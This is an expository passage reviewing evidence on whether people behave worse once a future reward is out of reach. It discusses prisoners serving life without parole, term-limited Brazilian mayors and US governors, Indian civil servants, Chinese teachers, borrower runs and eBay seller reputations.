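In the largest comparison, *Nothing to Lose?*, Cunningham and Sorensen (2006) studied 1,897 Florida prisoners serving life without parole and 7,147 serving sentences of ten years or more. All had entered prison between 1998 and 2002 and were in close custody, a high security level. Because some had been inside for one year and others for almost six, the researchers estimated how long prisoners in each group went before doing something potentially violent. The two groups differed little on this measure or in other misconduct.

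Cunningham and Sorensen conclude that prisoners who are ineligible for parole are a stabilising force. That goes further than their results, which show only that these prisoners behaved about as well as others at the same security level.

The Florida comparison is also a weak test of whether incentives matter. Florida by then made prisoners serve 85 percent of their sentences, so good conduct could shorten a 20-year sentence by three years at most. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, those three years of freedom, starting 17 years from now, are worth less than six months of freedom today. Most of the comparison group knew they would get out but could do little to get out sooner. If conduct depends on how much prisoners can gain by behaving well, rather than on hope of release, the two groups should have behaved much alike, and they did.

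Prisoners serving life with parole are a better comparison, because a parole board decides whether they ever leave. Sorensen and Reidy compared them with prisoners serving life without parole and found no significant difference in the number of violations or in the time before the first one. Slightly more of those without parole broke rules at the start of their sentences. That share fell during the first 18 months, and after that the two groups were about the same.

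The missing reward does not easily explain why the gap appears so early. A parole hearing decades away gives a new prisoner little reason to behave, so the two groups should act alike at first and differ more as one group's hearing approaches. Shock or anger at the sentence seems a more likely cause of the early gap.

*Institutional Misconduct and Differential Parole Eligibility Among Capital Inmates* (Morris, Longmire and colleagues, 2010) studied people in Texas who had committed capital murder between 1987 and 1994 but had not been sentenced to death. Some had to wait 15 years before they could apply for parole, and others 35 to 40 years. The group with the longer wait was less likely to commit serious or violent misconduct. Discounting would predict the opposite, because with an annual discount factor of 0.9, release after 15 years counts for 21 percent of its value, while release after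 35 years counts for 2.5 percent.

Some evidence doesn't fit this pattern. Among 1,659 murderers who had recently entered Texas prisons, 16 percent of the capital murderers committed an assault in roughly their first 20 months, compared with 7 percent of other murderers and 4.5 percent of people convicted of lesser homicides. Capital murderers face the longest wait for parole, but they have also committed the worst crimes, and either or both could explain their higher assault rate.

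### Who is in each group

Nearly all of these comparisons have that problem. In Missouri, the prisoners without parole had committed first-degree murder, and those with parole had committed second-degree murder. In their Texas article, Cunningham and Sorensen found more assaults among capital murderers who were younger, had been in prison before, or had killed during a robbery or burglary. If one group contains more young robbers than the other, it may behave worse for reasons unrelated to parole.

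Researchers can adjust for age and criminal record, and the small differences between Sorensen and Wrinkle's groups disappeared once they adjusted for other characteristics. Custody level is harder to adjust for because prisons often put people in high security for having a long sentence, whatever their conduct. Someone with a ten-year sentence may need a worse record to end up in the same unit. A comparison within one security level could therefore set ordinary lifers against unusually difficult prisoners with shorter sentences, and the lifers would look well behaved by comparison even if losing hope had made their behavior worse.

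Potosi probably has this problem too, since it is a high-security prison. The researchers also observed the groups for different lengths of time, on average 1.5 years for parole-eligible prisoners, 4.3 years for those serving life without parole, and 6.7 years for those with death sentences. Suppose everyone commits 0.4 assaults a year in the first two years and 0.05 a year after that. A prisoner observed for his first year and a half would have a rate of 0.4 a year, while one observed for his first six years would have a rate of 0.17, although both behaved the same way. A fourfold gap between the groups is therefore much weaker evidence of a difference in behavior than it seems.

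The prisoners eligible for parole may not have had much hope either. The Sentencing Project (2004), a research and advocacy group, quoted Georgia's parole board as calling parole from a life sentence "a rare commodity". If prisoners serving life with parole believe this, comparing them with prisoners serving life without parole means comparing people who have very little hope with people who have none.

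Finally, nobody has observed the same prisoner with and without hope of release. The reforms in Georgia and Arizona allowed a closer comparison, because people who had committed similar crimes at about the same time faced different rules. The prisoners in the Texas study were also similar in that they had all committed capital murder. But their crimes were spread over seven years, and the prisons and the people entering them could have changed in that time.

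The reforms in Georgia and Arizona also mostly affected prisoners who would be out within a few years. Early release was close enough for them to care about, and they could treat prison as something to get through. Prisoners who expect to die in prison have more reason to care what their life there is like.

### What a lifer can still lose

The differences between these groups could mask a moderate effect of lost hope, but not one large enough to make lifers uncontrollable as a group. Something other than the prospect of parole must therefore keep most of them out of serious trouble.

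Johnson and Dobrzanska, in *Mature Coping Among Life-Sentenced Inmates*, think these prisoners cooperate because of the life they build inside. Johnson interviewed 15 men serving life for murder, with or without parole, in Maryland and Pennsylvania between 2001 and 2004. One read religious books for two hours every morning and then the sports pages. He wrote letters for three hours, exercised, played Scrabble or chess with other lifers and ended the day with Bible study. Another spent almost the whole day in his cell with television and video games, and came out only when the common room was empty.

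The men valued these routines, which might seem suffocating to an outsider, and avoided fights partly to protect them. "You can lose anything at any time," one man said. Violence, even in self-defence, can send a prisoner to segregation, and when he comes out he may have to start again in a different unit among strangers.

A prisoner with many years left has more years of privileges to lose than one who is about to leave. Suppose a good job and a quiet cell are together worth 1 a year to a prisoner, and he would lose both for the rest of his sentence if he got into one fight. With a discount factor of 0.9, he would lose 1.9 if he had two years left, 7.9 if he had 15 and 9.9 if he had 40. This could help to explain why the Texas prisoners with the longer wait behaved better. The explanation depends on the loss being permanent, though. If prisoners could win everything back after a year, all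 three would lose 1.

Lifers also seem to see themselves as residents. Some told researchers that short-term prisoners are rowdy "tourists" who make the place worse for everyone who has to live there. Older lifers mentor younger prisoners, and one man Johnson interviewed said he stepped in to prevent violence.

Johnson met his interviewees while working as a defence expert in death penalty cases, and all but one were well adjusted, so he probably didn't meet many men who had given up. Johnson and Dobrzanska describe the men's record of about one infraction a year as low, but it is almost the same as the average of 0.94 in Kuziemko's Georgia sample. The men may still have behaved better than most prisoners, because states record infractions differently, but the similar figures make their good conduct harder to judge.

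They also mention Jack Abbott, a prisoner and author who by his own account regularly attacked officers, and who spent years in close confinement. They think few lifers can keep this up. But Abbott's case may show that once a prison has taken nearly everything away, each new punishment adds little. Some people have proposed holding everyone sentenced to life without parole under harsh and restrictive conditions from the start. If privileges keep these prisoners in order, the policy would create the kind of prisoner it is meant to control, one with nothing to lose.

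Prisons already withhold some of these substitute rewards, often to save course places for people who will be released. In a 2012 national survey of people sentenced to life as minors, 61 percent said they were receiving no rehabilitative services. Some had already used all the services available, but others couldn't take part because of their sentence.

Ageing can more simply explain why lifers cause less trouble than the average prisoner. According to The Sentencing Project's *A Matter of Life*, people aged 55 or over make up nearly two-fifths of those serving life sentences, and older prisoners are less violent almost everywhere. But ageing can't explain why lifers with and without the possibility of parole behave so similarly, because both groups age at the same rate.

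### Hope that the law will change

Prisoners may also doubt that "without parole" means they will never be released. A governor can grant clemency, and a court or legislature can change the law. Johnson and Dobrzanska think that lifers who stay out of trouble for decades have a "hard-won faith" that their conduct may one day help to free them.

Brian Dorsey, who was on death row at Potosi, had a clean record for more than 17 years. He lived in the prison's honour dormitory and worked as its barber, cutting the hair of officers and wardens. More than 70 correctional officers supported his request for clemency, but Missouri executed him in 2024. His good conduct could have come from hope, from the job and the dormitory, or from his character, and we can't tell which from one case.

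This kind of hope has little expected value. Suppose a young prisoner sees a 10 percent chance that the law will change in 20 years, and that a clean record would then give him 30 years of freedom. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about six weeks of freedom today, a small reward for avoiding fights for two decades. If hope has a large effect on lifers, it probably works in some other way, perhaps by making their lives seem worth the effort.

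In Miller v. Alabama (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not make life without parole mandatory for people who had killed before they turned 18. In 2016, it applied the ruling to people already serving such sentences. By 2018, courts had resentenced about 1,700 of the 2,100 people affected, and nearly 400 were free. *US-wide study finds state, racial disparities in outcomes of juvenile lifers* (Stein, 2024) reports that resentencing and release rates differed between states in a study of more than 2,900 people.

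Abrams, Canlione and Applegarth (2020), in *Growing Up Behind Bars*, interviewed ten men in California who had won release under the state's new laws for young offenders. All had received death or life sentences for killings committed at age 20 or younger, and they had spent between 21 and 44.5 years in prison. The researchers expected such sentences to discourage change, since young prisoners have less reason to reform if they think they will never be free. But most of the men said they had turned away from violence before they had any real hope of getting out.

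Three of them changed almost immediately. Two, called Miguel and Allen in the study, were serving life without parole, and the third had originally been sentenced to death. Soon after the killing, before his arrest, Allen decided not to hurt anyone again. His sentence kept him out of classes, so he educated himself by reading. Miguel turned to Christianity in the county jail and wanted to be a good person even if he was going to die in prison.

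The six men whose sentences allowed parole from the beginning took much longer. Darryl, who received 25 years to life at 17, assaulted an officer within weeks to earn respect. Several others spent a decade or more in gangs. The possibility of parole seems to have had little effect on them early on, and many assumed they would die in prison anyway.

These ten cases don't show that a hopeless sentence reforms people faster, because all ten men had convinced a judge or a parole board that they had changed. Miguel and Allen were also among the first people freed under the law for those with life without parole, who were probably the ones with the best records. Men with the same sentence who never changed were still in prison, where the researchers couldn't meet them. The ten men were also looking back over decades, after years of explaining their reform to officials who wanted to hear that it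 was sincere.

The interviews are better evidence that different motives can matter at different times. Kent gave up violence while he thought he would probably never be released, because he wanted to be a good person. But he went on dealing drugs, which he thought harmed nobody. He stopped only after another lifer lost his parole date for dealing and Kent saw that the same could happen to him.

Allen had behaved well for years without hope when a lawyer told him she wouldn't let him die in prison. He said this gave him more determination, which he used to help other prisoners.

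### Release that prisoners doubt

Some prisoners have a legal right to be considered for release but don't expect it to help them. Missouri gave a parole review to people sentenced to life without parole as juveniles. According to Ankney's *Eighth Circuit Strands Missouri Prisoners Sentenced to Life Without Parole as Juveniles*, prisoners challenged the process, and a panel of three federal judges sided with them. The full court overruled the panel in 2022, and two of the panel's three judges dissented sharply. It is hard for prisoners to work towards release if they can't tell what the parole board wants.

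Other prisoners could seek parole but don't. In Quebec, people sentenced to more than six months can get parole after serving a third of their time. *Libération conditionnelle, réinsertion sociale et récidive criminelle*, a research summary from the Montreal institute CIRANO, reports that about half of them waive their hearing. A prisoner who plans to waive it has no parole to lose by misbehaving.

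Some prisoners may expect the board to refuse them parole. Others may prefer to finish their sentence rather than accept the conditions that come with parole. Suppose early freedom is worth 6 to a prisoner, living under the conditions would subtract 4, and preparing for the hearing subtracts 1. Parole would then be worth 2 to him before counting the preparation, so he should attend only if he thinks his chance of getting parole is above 50 percent. If the conditions subtracted only 1, a chance above 20 percent would be enough.

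The research fits this explanation, since people who waived their hearings would have faced more conditions than those the board released. Their personal characteristics, criminal history and crimes also strongly influenced the choice to waive. But many conditions may also mean that the board sees a prisoner as a high risk, so he could have good reason to expect a refusal. The two motives are hard to tell apart without asking the prisoners.

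CIRANO also reports that parole made some people less likely to reoffend within five years. This finding comes from borderline cases, where the decision depended mainly on how lenient the board members hearing the case usually were. If parole would have the same effect on prisoners who don't seek it, Quebec is losing some of its benefit because they don't want parole or don't believe in it.

Since 2015, Georgia has tried to give prisoners a clearer reward by letting them earn up to 12 performance credits for courses and prison jobs. Each credit makes their tentative parole date a month earlier. Filter's *The Imaginary Points We Earn in Prison, to Get Imaginary Parole*, written under a pseudonym by a man who has been in prison for over 30 years, describes how this works in practice.

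A prisoner can earn all 12 credits in less than two years, but experienced prisoners advise against starting early. An infraction can wipe out the credits, and staff sometimes punish a whole cell block for something one person did. If the chance of losing everything is 3 percent each month, a prisoner who earns all 12 credits five years before seeing the board has a 16 percent chance of keeping them until then, compared with 83 percent for one who earns them six months before. So prisoners wait, and the programme encourages good work mainly near the end, when it could have done so from the beginning.

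Collective punishment makes this worse, because even a perfectly behaved prisoner can lose his credits. The records may also be unreliable, and prisoners who get credit without attending class have no reason to attend. After many staff left in 2020, some classes existed only on the schedule. One prisoner told Filter that he spent his Friday mornings marking people present at classes nobody was expected to attend.

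The parole board told Filter that it awards more than 80 percent of the credits prisoners earn, and it granted 26,855 of them in 2023. Yet the number of people released on parole fell from 10,429 in 2020 to 5,863 in 2023. The board can award most credits and still release fewer people, because a credit only changes a tentative date and the board may refuse release when that date arrives. The fall in releases doesn't prove that credits are worthless, since the number of eligible prisoners or the seriousness of their crimes may have changed. Filter's account comes from a few prisoners, several of whom were not eligible for the credits, so it is better evidence of why people distrust the programme than of how often it fails them.

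From 2005 to 2012, judges in England and Wales could impose imprisonment for public protection, a sentence with a minimum term but no fixed end. After the minimum term, the Parole Board could release a prisoner only if it was satisfied that he no longer needed to be locked up to protect the public. Prisoners usually had to show this by completing courses meant to reduce their risk, but prisons had far too few places on these courses, and this often prevented release.

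James, Wells and Lee had minimum terms of two years or less. All three stayed in prison after those terms ended, waiting for courses they couldn't get. In James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that holding them without a real opportunity to progress was arbitrary and violated their right to liberty. The case was about the lawfulness of their detention, so it doesn't show whether prisoners in this position behaved worse. But while a man waited for a place, good conduct alone was unlikely to satisfy the parole board. The state could have given him a reason to try by running more courses.

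Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new cases. Ministry of Justice figures for March 2025 show about 1,000 people still in prison who had never been released from it, and about 1,500 who had been released and then recalled.

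## Officials, employees, borrowers and sellers with no future reward left

A mayor in his last permitted term can't earn another one, however well he governs, just as some prisoners can't earn release. But prisoners lose their chance of parole because of what they did or when they did it, while a mayor reaches his last term by winning an election. Voters may already have removed the laziest and most corrupt mayors, or they may have kept the ones who were best at hiding corruption. So if mayors behave differently in their last term, it may be because they can't earn another term, or because they differ from the mayors who lost. The same uncertainty applies to employees, borrowers and sellers.

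### Mayors in Brazil

Since 2000, Brazilian mayors have been able to run for a second consecutive term but not a third. In 2003 the federal government began to pick municipalities by public lottery and send auditors to check how they had spent federal money since 2001. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with a mayor in his first term and 206 with a mayor in his second. They counted money as corruptly spent if officials had rigged a purchase, diverted the funds or paid more than the market price. The town of Itapetinga, for example, announced each school lunch contract one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

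Corruption affected 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan describe this as 27 percent less theft where the mayor can still be re-elected. When they adjusted for the state, the date of the audit and many characteristics of the mayors and towns, the gap grew to 2.7 percentage points, or about US$55,000 in an average municipality.

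Towns were chosen for audit by lottery, but mayors' second terms were not assigned at random, so the two groups of towns could differ in other ways. Ferraz and Finan therefore looked at the 328 municipalities where the sitting mayor had run again in 2000, and compared those where he had barely won with those where he had barely lost, since such towns are probably much alike. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the method, but these estimates are imprecise because so few elections were close.

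Even a mayor who barely won re-election has proven electoral ability and four more years of experience than a first-term mayor. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election in 2004, so that both groups were equally successful. The gap in corruption was 4.0 points. But the government had published the audits before that election, which cost corrupt mayors votes, so the first-term winners were less corrupt than they would otherwise have been. When the comparison instead used first-term mayors whom a statistical model predicted would win, the gap was 3.4 points.

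Practice is harder to rule out, since a mayor may need several years to learn which officials will look away. Second-term mayors were still more corrupt, by 3.8 points, than first-term mayors who had already held the office in an earlier period. Ferraz and Finan also found no difference between the two groups in violations that voters would hardly notice or care about, such as badly stored medicine or a contract with too few bidders where the town still got what it paid for. If second-term mayors had simply become better at cheating, they should have committed more of these violations too. Ferraz and Finan admit that they can't fully exclude learning, and the main weakness of the study is that they never observe the same mayor in both terms.

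When the mayor's party held about 55 percent of the seats on the local council, first-term mayors were as corrupt as second-term mayors, who can't run again. A first-term mayor with that much support can expect to win reelection even if he steals, so he also has little to gain from honesty. A second measure of political competition gave a weaker and statistically uncertain result.

The findings on local media are more ambiguous. In towns without a radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were almost 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors, but in towns with either, the gap was only 1.4 points. Ferraz and Finan suggest that journalists reveal which mayors are corrupt by nature. A corrupt mayor then can't win re-election by behaving well for four years, so he takes what he can in his first term. But they note that the gap should be larger where there are media if journalists reveal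 what mayors did rather than what kind of people they are, so their theory could have explained either result.

### Governors in the United States

Soon after the Second World War, most American governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states began to allow two. This produced first-term governors who could not run again, first-term governors who could, and second-term governors who could not. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) used these three groups to separate the effect of lost incentives from differences between the governors themselves.

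Their model shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 60 of every 100 new governors are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 70 percent of the time if they don't, while incompetent ones always fail. If none can run again, none works hard, and 42 succeed. If they can run again and another term is worth the effort, the competent ones work hard and 60 succeed. Voters re-elect those 60, who stop working hard in their last term. Even so, 70 percent of them succeed, compared with 60 percent of the governors in their first term.

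Voters in this example re-elect governors who they know will slack, because a newcomer has only a 60 percent chance of success even if he tries. Each governor puts in less effort in the second term, but the average result improves because the incompetent governors are gone.

To measure the effect of losing the chance at reelection, Alt and colleagues compared first-term governors who could run again with those who couldn't. To measure the effect of competence, they compared second-term and first-term governors who couldn't run again. The data cover 1950 to 2000, except for the data on borrowing costs, which start in 1973. The table compares each group with first-term governors who couldn't run again.

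| Outcome | First term, can run again | Second term, cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 4.8% lower | About 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 3.9% lower | About 3.0% lower |
| Cost of borrowing | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Economic growth per year | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher (not significant) |

The two columns are nearly the same, so the harm from losing the chance of re-election roughly cancelled the benefit of voters' selection and the governors' experience. This explains why Besley and Case, who found in 1995 that term-limited governors taxed and spent more, saw the difference fade when they added later years. They had put all term-limited governors in one group. As states moved to two terms, more of that group had already won re-election, and their greater competence hid the effect of their weaker incentives.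 Comparing only second-term governors who had to leave with first-term governors who could stay would show a spending difference of less than 1 percent.

Ferraz and Finan had to make that comparison in Brazil, where every mayor could serve two terms. The real effect of losing the chance of re-election is larger than the gap in the audits if Brazilian voters also vote out bad mayors, and smaller if they tend to re-elect mayors who are skilled at both politics and theft.

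Alt and colleagues can't tell how much of the competence effect comes from selection and how much from experience, because nobody becomes an experienced governor without first being re-elected. They suggest looking for incumbents who are surprised by the chance to run again, for instance when a court strikes down a term limit. There is some sign of selection in states that had the same rules throughout. During their first terms, governors who later won re-election had taxes about 2.5 percent lower and growth almost 0.7 points higher than those who didn't.

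The larger problem is that higher spending doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. Alt and colleagues assume, as earlier research did, that a hard-working governor provides services more cheaply, and voters do tend to punish governors for fast growth in taxes and spending. But a governor who will never face voters again might spend more because he thinks the schools need it. Borrowing costs and economic growth are less open to this objection, though governors have limited control over them.

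States may also have changed their rules because of the governor they had at the time. Many let a popular governor benefit from the change, so a good first-term governor who had been due to leave could run again. When Alt and colleagues left out everyone who was in office during a change, the effects mostly stayed the same or grew. They also compared 11 states that had either a two-term limit or no limit throughout, adding more states for borrowing costs. All the second-term governors in this comparison had won reelection, and states paid 0.12 points more to borrow under those who had to leave than under those who could run again. Taxes were also about 3 percent higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker, and spending and growth did not clearly differ.

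### Civil servants who joined too late

The Indian Administrative Service runs the main government departments of India and its states. It had about 3,600 centrally recruited officers in 2014. Officers enter through an extremely competitive exam, almost never lose their jobs, and become eligible for promotion after fixed periods, the last of them after 30 years. Until 1998 they had to retire at 58. Someone who joined at 25 could therefore become eligible for the last promotion at 55, but someone who joined at 29 would not have been eligible until 59, a year after mandatory retirement.

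The older recruit therefore knew from his first day that he would never reach the top grade, whatever he did. That grade pays on average 25 percent more than the one below it, and the pension depends on final salary. In *The Glittering Prizes*, Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019) asked politicians, journalists, business associations, other civil servants and civil society groups in 14 states to rate the officers they knew. Respondents scored the officers from 1 to 5 on effectiveness, honesty, concern for the poor, resistance to improper political pressure and overall performance.

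People rated officers who couldn't reach the top as less effective, less concerned for the poor, easier to pressure and worse overall. Bertrand and colleagues don't list honesty among the differences. These officers may have put in less effort without taking more bribes, although their superiors suspended them more often.

People who join at 29 may differ from those who join at 25 in many ways. Some will have failed the exam several times, and the service admits people from reserved groups at older ages. In 1998, however, the government raised the retirement age to 60, which put the top grade within reach of someone who had joined at 29. Among officers who entered after the reform, older recruits no longer got worse ratings. The improvement was concentrated at the entry ages where the two extra years made the top grade reachable. Someone who joined at 33 still couldn't serve 30 years, so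 the top grade remained out of reach.

A later retirement age might also have attracted more ambitious older candidates, but they can't explain the change in suspensions among officers who had joined before the reform. Bertrand and colleagues found that before 1998, those who couldn't reach the top were more likely to be suspended than their colleagues, and that afterwards the difference disappeared. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to observing the same people with and without a reward to earn.

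Another test uses the rule that assigns new officers to states almost at random. Of two people who join at the same age, one may end up with mostly younger colleagues and the other with mostly older ones. Younger colleagues can wait longer for one of the few top posts, so an officer surrounded by them has a worse chance of getting one. People rated such officers as less effective and less able to resist political pressure, and the 1998 reform reduced this gap too.

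The study's weak point is how it measures performance. When everyone knows that an officer has no chance of reaching the top, people may stop returning his calls, and he may seem less effective even though he works as hard as ever. He may also be safer to suspend, because he will never be able to retaliate. Both problems, like a loss of motivation, would shrink once the reform made promotion to the top possible again. The reform therefore shows that prospects matter, but it can't show that they matter only through the officer's own effort.

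### Teachers who are passed over

Schoolteachers in Gansu, a province in western China, also depend on promotion for higher pay, but they lose hope gradually. Each year a district committee grades them as excellent, good, pass or fail. The grade depends on lesson preparation, attitude, attendance and, usually most of all, students' test scores. Teachers can apply for promotion after a fixed number of years if they have had one "excellent" or two "good" grades in the past five years. The county then decides how many promotions to give.

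Karachiwalla and Park (2017), in *Promotion Incentives in the Public Sector*, reconstructed the careers of primary and middle school teachers. Teachers' performance rose in the years before they became eligible for promotion and fell if they were repeatedly passed over. They also performed better when promotion brought a larger raise.

Discounting predicts the rise before eligibility, since the reward is getting closer. The five-year rule may also explain some of it. A teacher who is seven years from eligibility can't use this year's grade to qualify, because it will have expired by then. Good work before the last five years doesn't help her meet the rule, although the committee may still consider her longer record when it chooses among the applicants.

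Effort could fall after repeated failure because a teacher learns about her own chances. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong or a weak candidate. A strong candidate has a 50 percent chance of promotion each year if she works hard and 30 percent if she doesn't, while a weak one has 10 percent and 8 percent. At first, hard work seems to raise her chance by 11 percentage points. If she works hard for three years and is passed over each time, the probability that she is a strong candidate falls to about 15 percent, and hard work now seems to add less than 5 points. The rules and the pay have not changed, and she may still be a strong candidate who was unlucky.

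The most and least able teachers performed worse in districts with more competitors. When there are only a few competitors, a mediocre teacher can be promoted by luck and an excellent one passed over, so both have some reason to try. With many, the standard needed for promotion becomes more predictable, so the best teachers can be fairly sure of meeting it and the weakest of missing it. Effort then matters mainly to teachers close to the standard.

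Few of these changes can come from teachers leaving, because there were almost no private schools to move to and county officials could block a transfer to another county. But teachers whose work was already getting worse would be more likely to be passed over, so those passed over several times are not a random group. Committees might also favour someone who needs one more good grade to qualify. Karachiwalla and Park found that higher grades went with better test scores and with differences in how teachers used their time, so the grades seem to measure real work, though committees could still be a little generous shortly before promotion.

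### Borrowers who expect their lender to fail

A borrower who defaults can make other borrowers less likely to get their reward, whereas a mayor who steals doesn't make it harder for other mayors to win re-election. Many lenders in poor countries can't rely on courts or collateral, so people repay mainly because they want another loan. That reward disappears for everyone if the lender goes out of business, which is most likely when borrowers stop repaying. Borrowers who expect others to default therefore have less reason to repay, which can lead to what Bond and Rai (2008), in *Borrower Runs*, call a borrower run.

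Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers who each owe 100. It can survive if at least 70 of them repay, and it gives new loans only to those who repay. The borrowers differ in how much they value future loans. Each repays if that value, multiplied by the chance that the lender survives, is more than 100.

| Borrowers | Value of future loans | Chance of survival needed to make repaying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
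| 20 | 110 | 91% |
| 20 | 125 | 80% |
| 20 | 150 | 67% |
| 40 | 200 | 50% |

When everyone is sure that the lender will survive, all 100 borrowers repay, and each is better off for doing so. Then a rumour spreads that the lender is in trouble, and borrowers put its chance of survival at 85 percent. The 20 who value future loans least expect repaying 100 to bring them future loans worth only 93.5, so they default. The lender could absorb this, because the other 80 are still willing to repay.

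But the other borrowers hear about the defaults, and their estimate of the lender's chances falls to 75 percent. This is too low for the next 20, who also default. Only 60 are left, which is fewer than the lender needs. They realise that repaying would not earn them future loans, so they default too, including the 40 who value future loans at twice what they owe.

The rumour may have been false. At the end of the run, nobody is any poorer or less honest than before, and the lender has not broken a promise. Each default made the reward a little less likely for the other borrowers, until none of them could earn it. The borrowers as a group would have preferred to repay, but one who sees this happening can't stop it, because her repayment is only one of the 70 that the lender needs.

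Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a borrower does better by repaying as long as enough others repay, so she needs confidence that they will. In group lending with joint liability, by contrast, members must cover each other's debts, and one may default because she would be punished for the others' defaults anyway. In the published version, Bond and Rai (2009) stress that their borrowers are not liable for each other, so only the lender's survival connects them.

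Bond and Rai conclude that the lender must give borrowers a stronger incentive to repay than it would need if they ignored each other. In the example, if the lender made future loans worth 120 instead of 110 to the first group, those borrowers would expect to get 102 in return for repaying 100 after the rumour, and the run would not start. But better terms cost the lender money, and they have no effect on a borrower who is already certain that the lender will fail.

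This is a theory, and real defaults are hard to interpret. When thousands of borrowers stop paying and their lender collapses, the borrowers may have panicked, or a bad harvest may have left them with no money. Breza studied a case in which every borrower temporarily defaulted on a small loan at the same time. Because the borrowers were at different points in their loans, some had stronger reasons than others to start paying again. Someone with little left to pay could qualify for a new loan by repaying less than someone who had only just borrowed. Breza could therefore compare borrowers whose peers had strong reasons to repay with those whose peers had weak reasons.

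Breza estimates that a borrower is 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay if all her peers repay. This supports the idea that defaults spread, but peers can influence each other through shame, advice or mutual help as well as through fears about the lender. Peers can also encourage repayment as well as default, and Breza calculates that, overall, peer effects raised repayment and the lender's profits.

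### Sellers with a damaged reputation

Good ratings give an eBay seller a reason to be honest, just as the prospect of another loan gives a borrower a reason to repay. Buyers who have never met the seller trust him because others were satisfied, and he could lose that trust if he didn't mention that a vase was chipped. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed sellers' histories in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* to see what happened once a seller's record was no longer perfect.

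A typical seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would reach 163 after ten weeks of growth, or fall to 43 after ten weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and hurt sales much less.

In the model by Cabral and Hortacsu, buyers can't see what kind of person the seller is or how much care he takes. A perfect record is valuable and easily spoiled, so he protects it. After the first complaint he has less to protect, so he takes less care and gets more complaints. He still has something to lose, unlike a prisoner who has forfeited parole, which may be why his conduct gets only somewhat worse.

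Differences between sellers could produce the same pattern even if no seller changed. Suppose half of all sellers are careful and get a negative rating on 1 percent of their sales, while the other half are careless and get one on 3 percent. The average is 2 percent. But three quarters of the sellers who receive the next negative rating will be careless, so the average for those who receive it is 2.5 percent. Complaints would seem to come 25 percent faster after the first one, which is the figure for eBay. Comparing each seller's later record with his earlier one reduces this problem. Buyers might also become readier to complain once somebody else has, but second complaints were no nastier in tone than first ones, which suggests that the sellers changed rather than the buyers.

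Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some had probably decided to quit and stopped caring about their record, as players do in the last round of a game. Others may have quit because of the bad ratings, or neglected their customers because of an illness or a new job. The timing alone can't separate these explanations.

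A seller who leaves may come back under a new name, which limits how much a bad record can cost him. If the record would reduce his future profits by 500, but he can build up a new identity for 200, he stands to lose only 200. Cabral and Hortacsu point out that a newcomer can collect favourable ratings cheaply by buying things before he starts to sell. They expect better sellers to gain more from doing this.

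### How large the changes were

The size of these effects depends heavily on how one expresses them. In Brazil, the share of money lost to corruption was about a third higher under second-term mayors, but the share free of detected corruption fell only 2 percent, from 94.5 to 92.6 percent. Laboratory results, such as the 56 percent fall in returned cooperation at Tilburg, look far more dramatic partly because researchers usually report them as a fall in good behavior.

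Even so, most officials kept doing most of their job. A mayor in his last term still has to think about his colleagues, his reputation in the town and the possibility of prison. He might also hope to return to office later, although only 12 percent of second-term mayors in the period Ferraz and Finan studied won the next election they could run in.

Losing a future reward seems to change actions that one person controls more than results that depend on many people. Rule-breaking in Arizona's prisons rose by 22 to 55 percent, complaints on eBay came 25 percent faster, and state spending rose by about 5 percent. A governor who stops trying can't change a budget much, because the legislature also votes on it and most of it pays for things the state was already doing, so his own effort may have fallen by far more than 5 percent. The Indian ratings can't be compared with these figures, because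 nobody knows how big a change half a point of effectiveness is.

The people in these studies also lost different amounts of future reward. An Indian officer who couldn't reach the top could still earn several promotions below it, and an eBay seller with one complaint still had most of his reputation. So a larger change in behavior in one study doesn't mean the people in it cared more about rewards.

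Some kinds of good conduct may survive better than others. Alt and colleagues cite two studies of retiring members of the US Congress, who turned up for fewer votes but didn't significantly change how they voted. Other researchers found that members voted more according to their own opinions in their last term. Turning up takes time and effort, while a politician who agreed with his voters all along may give up nothing by voting as before.

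Brazilian mayors in their last term were more corrupt than first-term mayors, but the gap was smaller in towns with a resident judge. It was about 1.2 points in those towns and 4.9 points in towns without a judge. This difference is only weakly significant, and towns with judges tend to be larger and richer, which could also explain it. But a mayor who no longer needs votes can still be prosecuted, and he is more likely to worry about that if there is a judge in his town.
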